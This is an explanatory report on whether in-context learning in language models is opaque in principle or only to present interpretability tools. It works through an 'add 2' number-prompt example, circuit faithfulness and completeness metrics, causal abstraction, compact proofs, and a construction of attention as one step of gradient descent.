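# Is in-context learning a black box in principle, or only to present interpretability tools?

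## In-context learning and what it means to call it a black box

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task, or improve at a familiar one, from information in its prompt while its weights stay the same. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, who described a model that receives an instruction, a few demonstrations of a task, or both, and completes further instances "simply by predicting what comes next".

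Take this prompt:

> 3→5, 10→12, 7→?

The question mark shows where the model has to answer; the text it receives ends with the last arrow. A capable model answers 9. Nothing in the prompt states the rule "add 2", so the model has to infer it from two pairs of numbers.

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, ran a larger version of this test. They gave models five pairs of numbers, in which the second number was always the first plus the same constant, from 1 to 30, and then a new number to complete. Meta's open model Llama-3 answered correctly 87% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 90%. They chose arithmetic because the new number alone gives no hint of the constant. In a prompt that matches products to companies, a model could answer "apple" for "iPhone 5" without using the examples.

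The two pairs do not determine the answer. The formula x² − 12x + 32 also turns 3 into 5 and 10 into 12, but it turns 7 into −3. So the answer 9 depends on something in the weights that favours adding 2 over the quadratic, and an explanation of in-context learning has to account for that bias as well as the arithmetic.

Number pairs are about the simplest case of in-context learning. In an example from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the prompt labels complaints "bar" and pleasant evenings "foo", and the model labels a new sentence correctly although nothing in its training gave "foo" that meaning. Ordinary machine learning would learn these labels by adjusting weights over many examples. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes in-context learning as shifting the burden of learning from slow changes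 to the parameters to a fast computation inside a fixed network.

### How a transformer processes the prompt

The network is nearly always a transformer. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector starts the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, the model that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers.

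The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has two blocks, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron or MLP. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the update in two lines, here with lighter notation:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x)$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

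Both blocks only add to the vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the blocks added. This is why researchers can ask what one particular part contributed.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector *q* at the current position, and a key *k* and a value *v* at each position it can see, meaning the current one and those before it. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head brings over. Leaving out a scaling constant and a final matrix, the head's output at position *i* is

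$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The shares *a* always add up to 1, so a head's attention is never zero everywhere, even when nothing is relevant. The MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions.

In the number prompt, the model produces its answer from the vector at the last arrow, which at first represents only an arrow. Everything the answer depends on (the 7, the earlier pairs, the relation between 3 and 5) has to reach that position through attention, either directly or through other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector there into a score for every possible next token, and "9" should score highest.

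If the prompt changes from examples of "add 2" to "3→8, 10→15, 7→", the answer should become 12. The weights stay the same, and only the activations, the intermediate values the network computes during a run, change. Whatever represents "add 2" must therefore be in the activations, and whatever produces it must be in the weights.

### The learning procedure and the learned rule

That gives two things to explain. The learned rule, such as "add 2", is what the model extracts from a particular prompt. The learning procedure is the fixed computation, stored in the weights, that extracts the rule from each prompt, whether that rule is "add 2", "add 5" or "translate from French".

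Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, put the distinction into an equation. Write *T* for the model, *S* for the demonstrations and *x* for the query. Their hypothesis is that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, A(S))$$

where *A* turns the demonstrations into a vector that encodes the rule, and *f* applies the rule to the query without looking at the demonstrations again. In the number prompt, *S* is the two pairs, *x* is 7, *A(S)* encodes "add 2" and *f* returns 9.

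A real model need not separate learning a rule from applying it so neatly. Every layer has access to both the demonstrations and the query, and Hendel and colleagues point out that the model could work like a nearest-neighbour method, which keeps the examples and compares each new case with them. For the simple tasks they tried, though, a single activation could replace the demonstrations reasonably well. Gao and Gao found something closer to a lookup when models label sentences with invented words. Each label's position in the prompt stores the class of the sentence before it, and attention heads at the end of the prompt match the new sentence against those stored classes. In that case, the learned rule amounts to the stored examples plus a way of matching new sentences against them.

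Researchers can identify the rule a model has learned from a prompt without explaining how it learned that rule. Suppose someone demonstrates that after the number prompt the model computes x + 2, and points to the activation that holds the 2. We would then know what the model learned, but not how it got from the pairs to the 2, or what it would extract from pairs that disagree, such as 3→5 and 10→13. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, writing that they do not explain how the vector forms or how the model uses it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, has since provided part of the explanation. It reports that each example contributes a small signal about the task and that the model roughly sums these signals, giving more weight to the clearer examples.

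Conversely, a researcher could know that a model fits a straight line to the pairs without knowing how the network carries out the resulting addition. She also might not know, without running the model, which rule it would arrive at from a long prompt full of mixed examples.

### An open box without a usable description

Engineers call a device a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. In-context learning is not literally a black box in this sense, because anyone can download Llama-3, read every weight and record every intermediate value as it answers the number prompt. Many commercial models can't be inspected this way, but that is because companies keep the weights private.

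A complete and accurate record of a model's arithmetic on one prompt would run to billions of multiplications, and it would help nobody predict what the model does with the next prompt. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made this point about trained networks generally in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Researchers have all the weights and elementary operations, and in that sense a complete description, yet they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. "Black box", in this use, means that a usable description is missing. Lillicrap and Kording take usable to mean compact, at least for now, because people can vary a compact description and apply it to new problems.

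They illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a Go position. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many others that would still improve play, and people have written whole books trying to distil the game, with limited success.

Lillicrap and Kording point out that practitioners understand the code that trains a network, which fits on a few pages, but not the network it produces. They recommend studying how a system learns rather than what it has learned. This advice is hard to apply to in-context learning because the learning procedure is itself a product of training, so nobody wrote it and there is no short program to read.

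The situation had not fundamentally changed by January 2026, when Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) surveyed the theory of large language models in *Beyond the Black Box*. They found that the field still treated the models largely as black boxes. They attributed this to the models' scale and to phenomena, including in-context learning, that do not appear in smaller models and are hard to explain within a single theoretical framework.

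### The agenda that named the problem

The phrase "black box" in this report's question comes from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda that lists 18 open problems. The first is headed "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box". Anwar and colleagues are worried because developers use in-context learning to steer models and attackers use it to get past safeguards. If nobody understands how it works, we can't predict well how a prompt will change a deployed model's behaviour.

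Anwar and colleagues sort the existing explanations into two rival theories. According to one, in-context learning is sophisticated pattern matching. Training gives the model heuristics closely tied to the training text, and the prompt selects among them. A model that has seen thousands of number lists would recognise "3→5, 10→12" as an instance of a familiar task. In some versions of this theory, the model infers which task or topic the text belongs to, while in others it retrieves a stored template and fills in the slots with tokens from the prompt.

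The other theory is that the model performs learned optimization, also called mesa-optimization. On this view, training produces weights that run an optimization algorithm, with its own objective, on the data in the prompt. Given the number prompt, the model might start with some line through the numbers and adjust it, layer by layer, until it fits both pairs. The main support for this theory is that transformers can approximate gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method for reducing a model's error, on simple statistical problems.

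Anwar and colleagues argue that each theory covers only part of the behaviour. The pattern-matching accounts address learning from demonstrations, but models also learn from other things, such as feedback during a conversation. Those accounts do not explain how a model learns several tasks in sequence within one prompt, or how it learns a task unlike anything in its training, and some of them assume training data far simpler than natural language. The evidence for learned optimization showed what transformers can do in controlled experiments, but it remained unclear whether a model trained on ordinary text does anything similar. Even for linear regression, one of the best-studied cases, researchers disagreed over which algorithm the transformer runs.

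The theories may also be less opposed than the agenda makes them look. Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set contained few processes, the networks learned to identify which one had produced a sequence and recall its statistics. When it contained many, they estimated the statistics from the prompt. The same architecture can therefore learn either method, though estimating statistics is not yet optimization.

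The agenda's other criticism is of the tools. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its parts and how they work together, relies heavily on three. Ablation removes a part's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Activation patching takes an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it at the same place in a run on another, to test its effect. Probing trains a simple classifier on the activations to find out what information they contain.

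On the number prompt, a researcher might patch one head's output from the "add 5" version into the "add 2" run and check whether the answer moves from 9 towards 12. A probe could show that the constant is readable from the activations at the last arrow, but not that the model uses it. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes causal from correlational evidence in this way, and classes patching as causal.

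Anwar and colleagues judged such techniques "not scalable and general enough" for a general account of in-context learning in a large model. They recommended case studies instead, with artificial limits on the prompt format and the task. Their section describes the state of theory and tools in 2024, and they list open questions on the assumption that better work could answer them. This is a milder claim than their heading, which sounds like a statement about in-context learning itself.

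Case studies can now trace a mechanism from the demonstrations through to the answer. Gao and Gao do this in three models of three to four billion parameters, and test each step by intervention. Their account covers sentence labelling with two classes and up to twelve demonstrations. It leaves out instructions, long-form tasks and prompts with many classes, so it describes one scenario in detail but isn't the general account that Anwar and colleagues found missing.

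### Four readings of the claim

"In-context learning is a black box" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Lillicrap and Kording raise a version of each for neural networks in general.

*No short description exists.* As with Go, there may be no description of the computation much shorter than the network. Lillicrap and Kording think this is likely for any system that performs broadly at human level, because most of what it knows comes from the world, which is full of details that can't be compressed. They do not expect an approximate description to help much either, since compressed versions tend to perform badly in complex domains. To establish this reading, someone would have to prove, or at least show with convincing measurements, that every description that reproduces the model's answers to a stated accuracy is nearly as long as the weights.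 A short program that predicted the model's answers to new prompts would refute this reading for the prompts the program covered.

Anwar and colleagues mention that Gemini 1.5 can translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, when the prompt contains instructional material. To do this, the model must extract a vocabulary and a good deal of grammar from that material, so the rule it learns cannot be short. The procedure it uses to learn the rule might still be short, just as training code is short compared with the network it produces.

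In-context learning could be a black box in principle if a short description of it exists but no feasible search would find it. Llama-3-8B-instruct has 1,024 attention heads, and so about 10³⁰⁸ subsets of heads that might matter. That number alone doesn't make the search infeasible, because Hu and colleagues found a small working set for their addition task by numerical optimization, without trying the subsets one by one. Showing that the search is infeasible would require a proof that it takes an impossible amount of computing even with full access to the weights, and some reason to believe that the hard cases include trained language models, not just networks constructed to be hard.

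*The description can be found, but no person could follow it.* Lillicrap and Kording allow that some future AI system might understand a network that people never will. To support this reading, someone would have to produce a description whose predictions hold up when a machine checks them, and show that trained people with plenty of time still cannot use it. This may be the hardest reading to establish, because what people can follow depends on the notation they have. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that someone may one day devise a language, somewhere between raw weights and plain English, for describing trained networks.

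*A description that people could follow exists and can be found, but present methods miss it.* This is the only reading on which the opacity comes from the tools. On the other three, it is fundamental in different senses, because it comes from the computation itself, the difficulty of the search, or the limits of human understanding. The best evidence for this reading would be a new method that explains a behaviour that older methods had left unexplained in the same model.

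Failure to explain a behaviour is much less informative than success. We would expect every current method to fail on some behaviours under any of the four readings, so no number of failed attempts can show that the opacity is fundamental. A success can rule out readings, but only for the behaviour it explains. A complete and checkable account of how Llama-3 gets from "3→5, 10→12, 7→" to 9 would rule out all three fundamental readings for addition prompts, but leave the question open for Kalamang.

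## What would count as an adequate explanation

The record of every multiplication behind Llama-3's answer to "3→5, 10→12, 7→" is too detailed to serve as an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) points out that such low-level facts give us no grasp of the principles behind a model's behaviour. "The model adds 2" is correct for this prompt but has too little detail, since it would be equally true of a pocket calculator. An adequate explanation needs a level of detail between these two, and philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several standards for choosing it.

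### Levels, mechanisms and transparency

Many discussions start from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. For the number prompt, the model must predict how a list continues, and adding 2 gives a good prediction. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical machinery, here the chips that carry out the arithmetic.

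Most of the uncertainty is at the algorithmic level, because different algorithms can give the same answer. A model could subtract 3 from 5 and 10 from 12, average the two differences and add the result to 7. It could also pick the example closest to 7, which is 10→12, and take 3 off the 12 because 7 is 3 less than 10. Both return 9, and they agree whenever all the pairs differ by the same amount. When the differences vary, as in "3→5, 10→16, 7→", averaging gives 7 + 4 = 11, while using the closest example gives 16 − 3 = 13. Someone who knows only that the model "adds 2" cannot predict which answer it will give.

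Researchers disagree about where the network's matrix multiplications belong in this scheme. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) treats them as the algorithm that turns input text into output text. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) assigns them to the implementation level. The second choice is more useful here, because counting the multiplications as the algorithm would leave nothing to discover at that level, yet Keller and Eisenmann themselves report that people fail to predict many of a model's capabilities from its objective, training data and architecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the missing algorithm described in enough detail to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode that someone could imagine turning into a working program.

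Marr's scheme identifies the missing description but gives no test of whether a proposed one is right. The mechanist account of explanation, which philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel developed largely for biology and neuroscience, is stricter. It requires researchers to identify the parts that produce a behaviour, what each part does and how the parts are organized, and then to test these claims by intervening on the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a version for neural networks and require a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. For the number prompt, that means tracing the 3 and the 5 from their positions to wherever the model compares them, and then tracing the result to the last arrow. If someone extracts a function vector without knowing how it formed, the chain still has a gap.

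The mechanist standard also constrains what a researcher may call a part's content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that an activation represents something. For an activation that supposedly represents "2", they come to this:

- The activation carries information about the constant, so a probe can read it.
- The model uses that information, so removing it makes the answers worse.
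- The activation can misrepresent. If a researcher inserts the corresponding activation from an "add 5" prompt, the model should treat the "add 2" prompt as an "add 5" prompt and answer 12.

The philosopher of science Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which *Contextual Trust* (2023) discusses alongside Marr's levels. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware used. Creel gives the example of a cosmic ray corrupting a sensitive detector, which only run transparency would reveal.

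*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies the distinction to the program with which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians could understand the procedure and the code, but the resulting proof was too long for anyone to survey. A language model answering the number prompt is nearly the reverse case. Anyone can record a full run of an open model, and the transformer's code is public, but nobody can read the algorithm for "add 2" off either. For in-context learning, then, the functional kind is the one we lack. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) adds that the task determines which kind is useful. An engineer tracing a hardware fault that once made the model answer 8 needs the record of that run, and knowing the algorithm would help her very little.

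### Scoring a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned the mechanist demand into measurable quantities. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 heads and devised three criteria for judging it.

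*M* is the whole model and *C* is the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. *F(C)* is the circuit's average performance, which they measured as its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that this difference is small:

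$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the two also stay close when a researcher removes the same parts from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

And it is minimal if it has no idle parts. For every part *v* of the circuit there should be some set *K* of other parts whose removal makes *v* matter, so that this is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

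The need for completeness is clearest in a model that has two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, while the model still can through the other route.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in GPT-2 that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their full circuit, which includes these backup heads, reached 87% of the model's performance, and removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious gap between the two. But when they searched for damaging sets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, on a task where the intact model scores 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup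 heads was more faithful, meaning that its score was closer to the intact model's (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), but even random removals showed it to be incomplete. The less complete of two explanations can therefore do better on faithfulness.

Researchers often report faithfulness as a percentage of the performance recovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90% of addition prompts correctly. A researcher replaces every part with its average, and accuracy drops to 10%. She then restores the parts in her proposed circuit, and it climbs to 74%. The circuit recovers

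$$\frac{74 - 10}{90 - 10} = \frac{64}{80} = 80\%$$

The missing fifth is 16 prompts in every 100, and she cannot tell from the percentage what went wrong on them. The circuit may lack some parts that help a little on every prompt, or the model may have a second method for certain sums. If all 16 involve carrying a digit, the circuit may fully explain addition without carrying but not explain addition with carrying at all. The loss may also come from the measurement, because the averages put the remaining parts into a state that never occurs in normal use. Wang and colleagues used averages partly because replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results. She can begin to separate these possibilities by looking at which prompts fail and by trying other replacement values.

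The 80% score is not fully reliable either, because it compares averages. The circuit can fail on prompts the model gets right and succeed on others it gets wrong. If the circuit and the model were each 90% accurate, the circuit would score 100%, even though the two could disagree on as many as 20 prompts in 100. The score also applies only to the set of prompts tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically found GPT-2 circuits on variants of the Mary-and-John task. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. An account of how a model adds 2 could also fail if someone rewrote the pairs as "3 becomes 5".

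### Causal abstraction

A table listing the right answer to every addition prompt would match a perfect model's outputs without explaining how the model produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. Causal abstraction is one way to test whether the steps match.

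The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm, the high-level model *H*. For the number prompt, *H* might work out one intermediate variable, the constant *K*, from the pairs and return *x* + *K*, where *x* is the new number. She then specifies which activations in the network, *Z*, are supposed to hold *K*. If *H* is a causal abstraction of the network, changing *Z* has the same effect on the network's answer as the matching change to *K* has on the algorithm's answer.

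The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the researcher predicts the output in advance. Suppose the base prompt is "3→5, 10→12, 7→" and the source prompt is "3→8, 10→15, 20→". The researcher runs the model on the source, records *Z*, and inserts it into a run on the base. If *Z* holds the constant, the model should add 5 to 7 and output 12. If *Z* holds the finished answer, the model should output 25. If it holds nothing relevant, the model should still output 9. The two prompts need different final numbers because if both ended in 7, the expected output would be 12 under either of the first two hypotheses.

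Repeating this over many pairs of base *b* and source *s* gives the interchange intervention accuracy. In simplified notation, for a set *P* of such pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\, M_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{K \leftarrow K(s)}(b) \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the network with swapped activations gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, and 0 otherwise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, and credits a method called distributed alignment search with making such tests practical in large language models. The tests needed this method because a network rarely dedicates neurons to a single concept. The constant is more likely to be a direction spread over many neurons that also encode other things, and Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such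 overlapping variables.

How much a high score explains depends on the algorithm the researcher tested. Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as a limiting case, in which *H* has only an input and an output. The version with a single variable *K* describes the learned rule but not how the model gets *K* from the pairs. Representing averaging or the nearest-example method would require further variables, such as the separate differences 5 − 3 and 12 − 10. To test the learning procedure, a researcher could swap one difference at a time and see whether the answer changes as the average would. She also has to limit how she matches variables to activations, because without limits she could make almost any algorithm fit.

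### How short a proof the explanation permits

Circuit scores and interchange tests rely on samples of prompts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone prove how well the model does on all of them. The theorem they want has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t) \sim D}\left[ f(l, M(t)) \right] \ge b$$

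Here *t* is an input, *l* is its correct label, *D* is the distribution they come from, and *f* is a score, in this case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is the model's true accuracy, and *b* is the accuracy that the proof guarantees. An explanation is good if it allows a short proof with *b* close to the true accuracy.

Running a model on every possible input gives a perfect bound on its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues did this for 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, that they had trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. The networks were right on 99.92% of them on average, and establishing this took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

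They then examined how the networks work and found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copies whatever it attends to. Using only part of this explanation, they proved that they only needed to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. This reduced the computation to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. Using the full explanation reduced it to about 2²¹ operations, but the best guarantee with that much computation was 70.2%, or 34.9% without one algebraic refinement.

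The guarantee shrinks because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In the invented circuit example, the researcher replaced the unexplained parts with averages, whereas Gross and colleagues in effect replace such parts with the worst possible values. When they simplified several matrices one by one, the small errors could in theory combine so badly that the guarantee became worthless, although the actual combined error was small. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel out. If they are right, a network could have a simple main algorithm that people understand and still permit no short proof.

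The standard is far out of reach for addition prompts. With five example pairs, constants from 1 to 30 and starting numbers from 1 to 100, a brute-force check would have to cover 3 × 10¹³ prompts. A proof that the model always extracts the right constant, and that its answer depends only on that constant and the new number, would reduce this to 3,000 cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls compact proofs a gold standard, but reports that nobody knew how to scale them to much larger models and still get informative bounds.

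### Explaining the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how a network learns rather than what it has learned, which implies a different standard. An adequate explanation would give the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and identify the training data. As evidence against explaining the trained network itself, they note that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks for classifying photographs below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand the compressed versions either.

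We know in outline how Llama-3 was trained, but this explains very little about how it answers the number prompt. Continuing lists well helps a model predict text, whether it does so by averaging the differences or by using the nearest example. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write of neural networks that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and the procedure a model uses to learn from its prompt is one of the things it learns in training.

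Lillicrap and Kording's argument can also be applied to in-context learning, with the prompt in place of the training data, the rule learned from the prompt in place of the trained network, and the learning procedure in place of the learning rule. On this version, we should explain the learning procedure rather than look for a short description of every rule it produces. That seems sensible, but the procedure itself may not have a short description. It came from training on an enormous amount of text, and it includes preferences such as the one for adding 2 over the quadratic. If it consists mostly of such preferences, about prices, dates, football scores and everything else people list, then it is full of the detail about the world that Lillicrap and Kording consider incompressible. A short description is much more plausible if the procedure is a general method with a few preferences added.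 We need evidence about actual models to find out which is true, because the argument doesn't settle it.

### Choosing between rival explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two groups published seemingly valid but incompatible accounts of how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. They propose choosing between rival explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from several schools in the philosophy of science and give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

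A fruitful explanation predicts observations that played no part in constructing it. Wang and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit this way. In the circuit, the model finds the right name by ruling out whichever name has appeared twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model ranked the wrong name above it 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. A comparable test for the number prompt would be to predict the model's answer to "3→5, 10→16, 7→" before running it.

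An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

$$\log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that explanation *E* gives to the observed data and *k(E)* is its complexity. Suppose someone adds an exception to "the model adds the average difference", saying that it does something else when the new number ends in 7. If it takes 15 bits to state the exception, and the logarithm is to base 2, the exception has to make the observations more than 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as probable to be worth including. A handful of odd answers would not justify it.

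Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers explain one task at a time and have few general principles about which circuits a model will contain. This is a serious weakness for explaining in-context learning, because we could find separate circuits for adding constants and for labelling complaints "bar" without knowing whether one learning procedure produces both.

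Their approach depends on a measure of simplicity, and they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on one. It also favours simple explanations of systems that may not be simple. In their philosophical paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. That is a reason to work as if the principle were true, but not evidence that it is. Assuming it when judging explanations would also rule out in advance the view that a correct description exists but no person could follow it.

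### Adequate for what

There may be no single standard for an adequate explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone also has to choose how to measure that precision. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) similarly hold that an explanation's value depends on its audience, which may be a regulator, a scientist, a company, a developer or the public.

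Whether the circuit that recovers 80% of performance is an adequate explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers may not need a circuit, because a formula fitted to past answers could predict them better. A developer who wants to stop the model from giving weight to a mistyped example needs to know where the model combines the examples, so the circuit is adequate if it includes that place. But the circuit provides almost no assurance that the model will never make a certain error, since the error could come from the unexplained part.

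Even assurance may not require an explanation of the mechanism. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that the justification for trusting an algorithm can come from outside it. We trust a calculator partly because of its record, though few of us could describe its circuits. Relying on a record works less well for in-context learning, because each new prompt can set a task that the model has no record on.

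Whether an explanation is adequate depends on its purpose and the precision required, but once those are fixed, it is a matter of fact. Asking whether in-context learning is a black box in principle is asking whether people can understand it, so predicting the model's answers is not enough. A guarantee of its behavior is unnecessary, because people can understand a mechanism without being able to prove how it will behave. An adequate explanation would describe both the learning algorithm and the rule it learns, predict what happens when researchers swap the model's internal states, and hold for prompts that were not used to construct it.

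| Standard | Evidence it demands for the number prompt |
|---|---|
| Marr's algorithmic level | Steps from the pairs to 9, in enough detail to write as a program |
| Mechanism | The parts, their activities and organization, with interventions on each link |
| Creel's transparency | Knowledge of the algorithm, of how the weights realize it, or of one recorded run |
| Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | A circuit that tracks the model, also under removals, and has no idle parts |
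| Causal abstraction | Swapped activations that change the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts |
| Compact proof | A guaranteed accuracy close to the true one, at far less cost than checking every prompt |
| Training recipe | The architecture, objective and learning rule, including the rule the model itself has learned |
| Explanatory virtues | Correct predictions for new prompts, from an account that no small change would improve |

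## Mathematical constructions of what a transformer could compute in context

Anyone could write a short program that averages the differences between pairs or copies from the nearest example. In 2022 two groups proved that a transformer can also carry out a learning algorithm, which isn't obvious given that it has only attention heads, MLPs and fixed weights. Both groups specified weights by hand and showed that a transformer with those weights runs a textbook algorithm on the examples in its prompt.

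### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the simpler construction. The task is linear regression. The prompt contains *N* examples, each an input *x* with an output *y*, and the model has to find a coefficient *w* such that *w* times the input comes close to the output. (If the input is a vector, so is *w*.) The usual measure of failure is the squared error:

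$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Gradient descent lowers this error by moving *w* a little in the direction in which the error falls fastest. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the change is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If *w* starts at zero, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the new coefficient is simply (η/*N*) times the sum of each output multiplied by its input. The prediction for a new input, the query *x_q*, is then

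$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

This has the form of attention. An ordinary attention head turns the matches between query and keys into shares that add up to 1. Linear attention skips that step and multiplies each value directly by its match, so its output is the sum of *v_i* (*k_i* · *q*). If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs, the query is the new input, and the head's final matrix multiplies everything by η/*N*, then the head's output is exactly the prediction that one gradient step would give.

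The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule "double it". With the query 3 and η = 0.4, the query matches the two inputs with strengths 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying these strengths by the outputs gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, which add up to 30, and 30 × 0.4/2 = 6. Gradient descent gives the same answer. The products of inputs and outputs add up to 2 + 8 = 10, so the coefficient is 10 × 0.4/2 = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

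The two routes differ only in where the brackets go. The attention head takes the first route and never computes the coefficient as a separate quantity, so a researcher who searched for an activation holding the learned rule would not find one, even in a network built by hand to run gradient descent.

I chose η = 0.4 because it fits these inputs exactly. If the second example were (3, 6), the same head would compute a coefficient of 4 and output 12. A fixed learning rate suits inputs of a certain size. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a real attention layer on such problems, its error grew quickly on inputs larger than those in training, as did the error of gradient descent.

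Stacking layers gives more steps. Each layer subtracts the part of every example's output that its step has explained, and the next layer works on the remainder. With η = 0.2, the first layer in the example predicts 3 and leaves remainders of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 1.5 to the prediction, the third adds 0.75, and the total approaches 6 with more layers.

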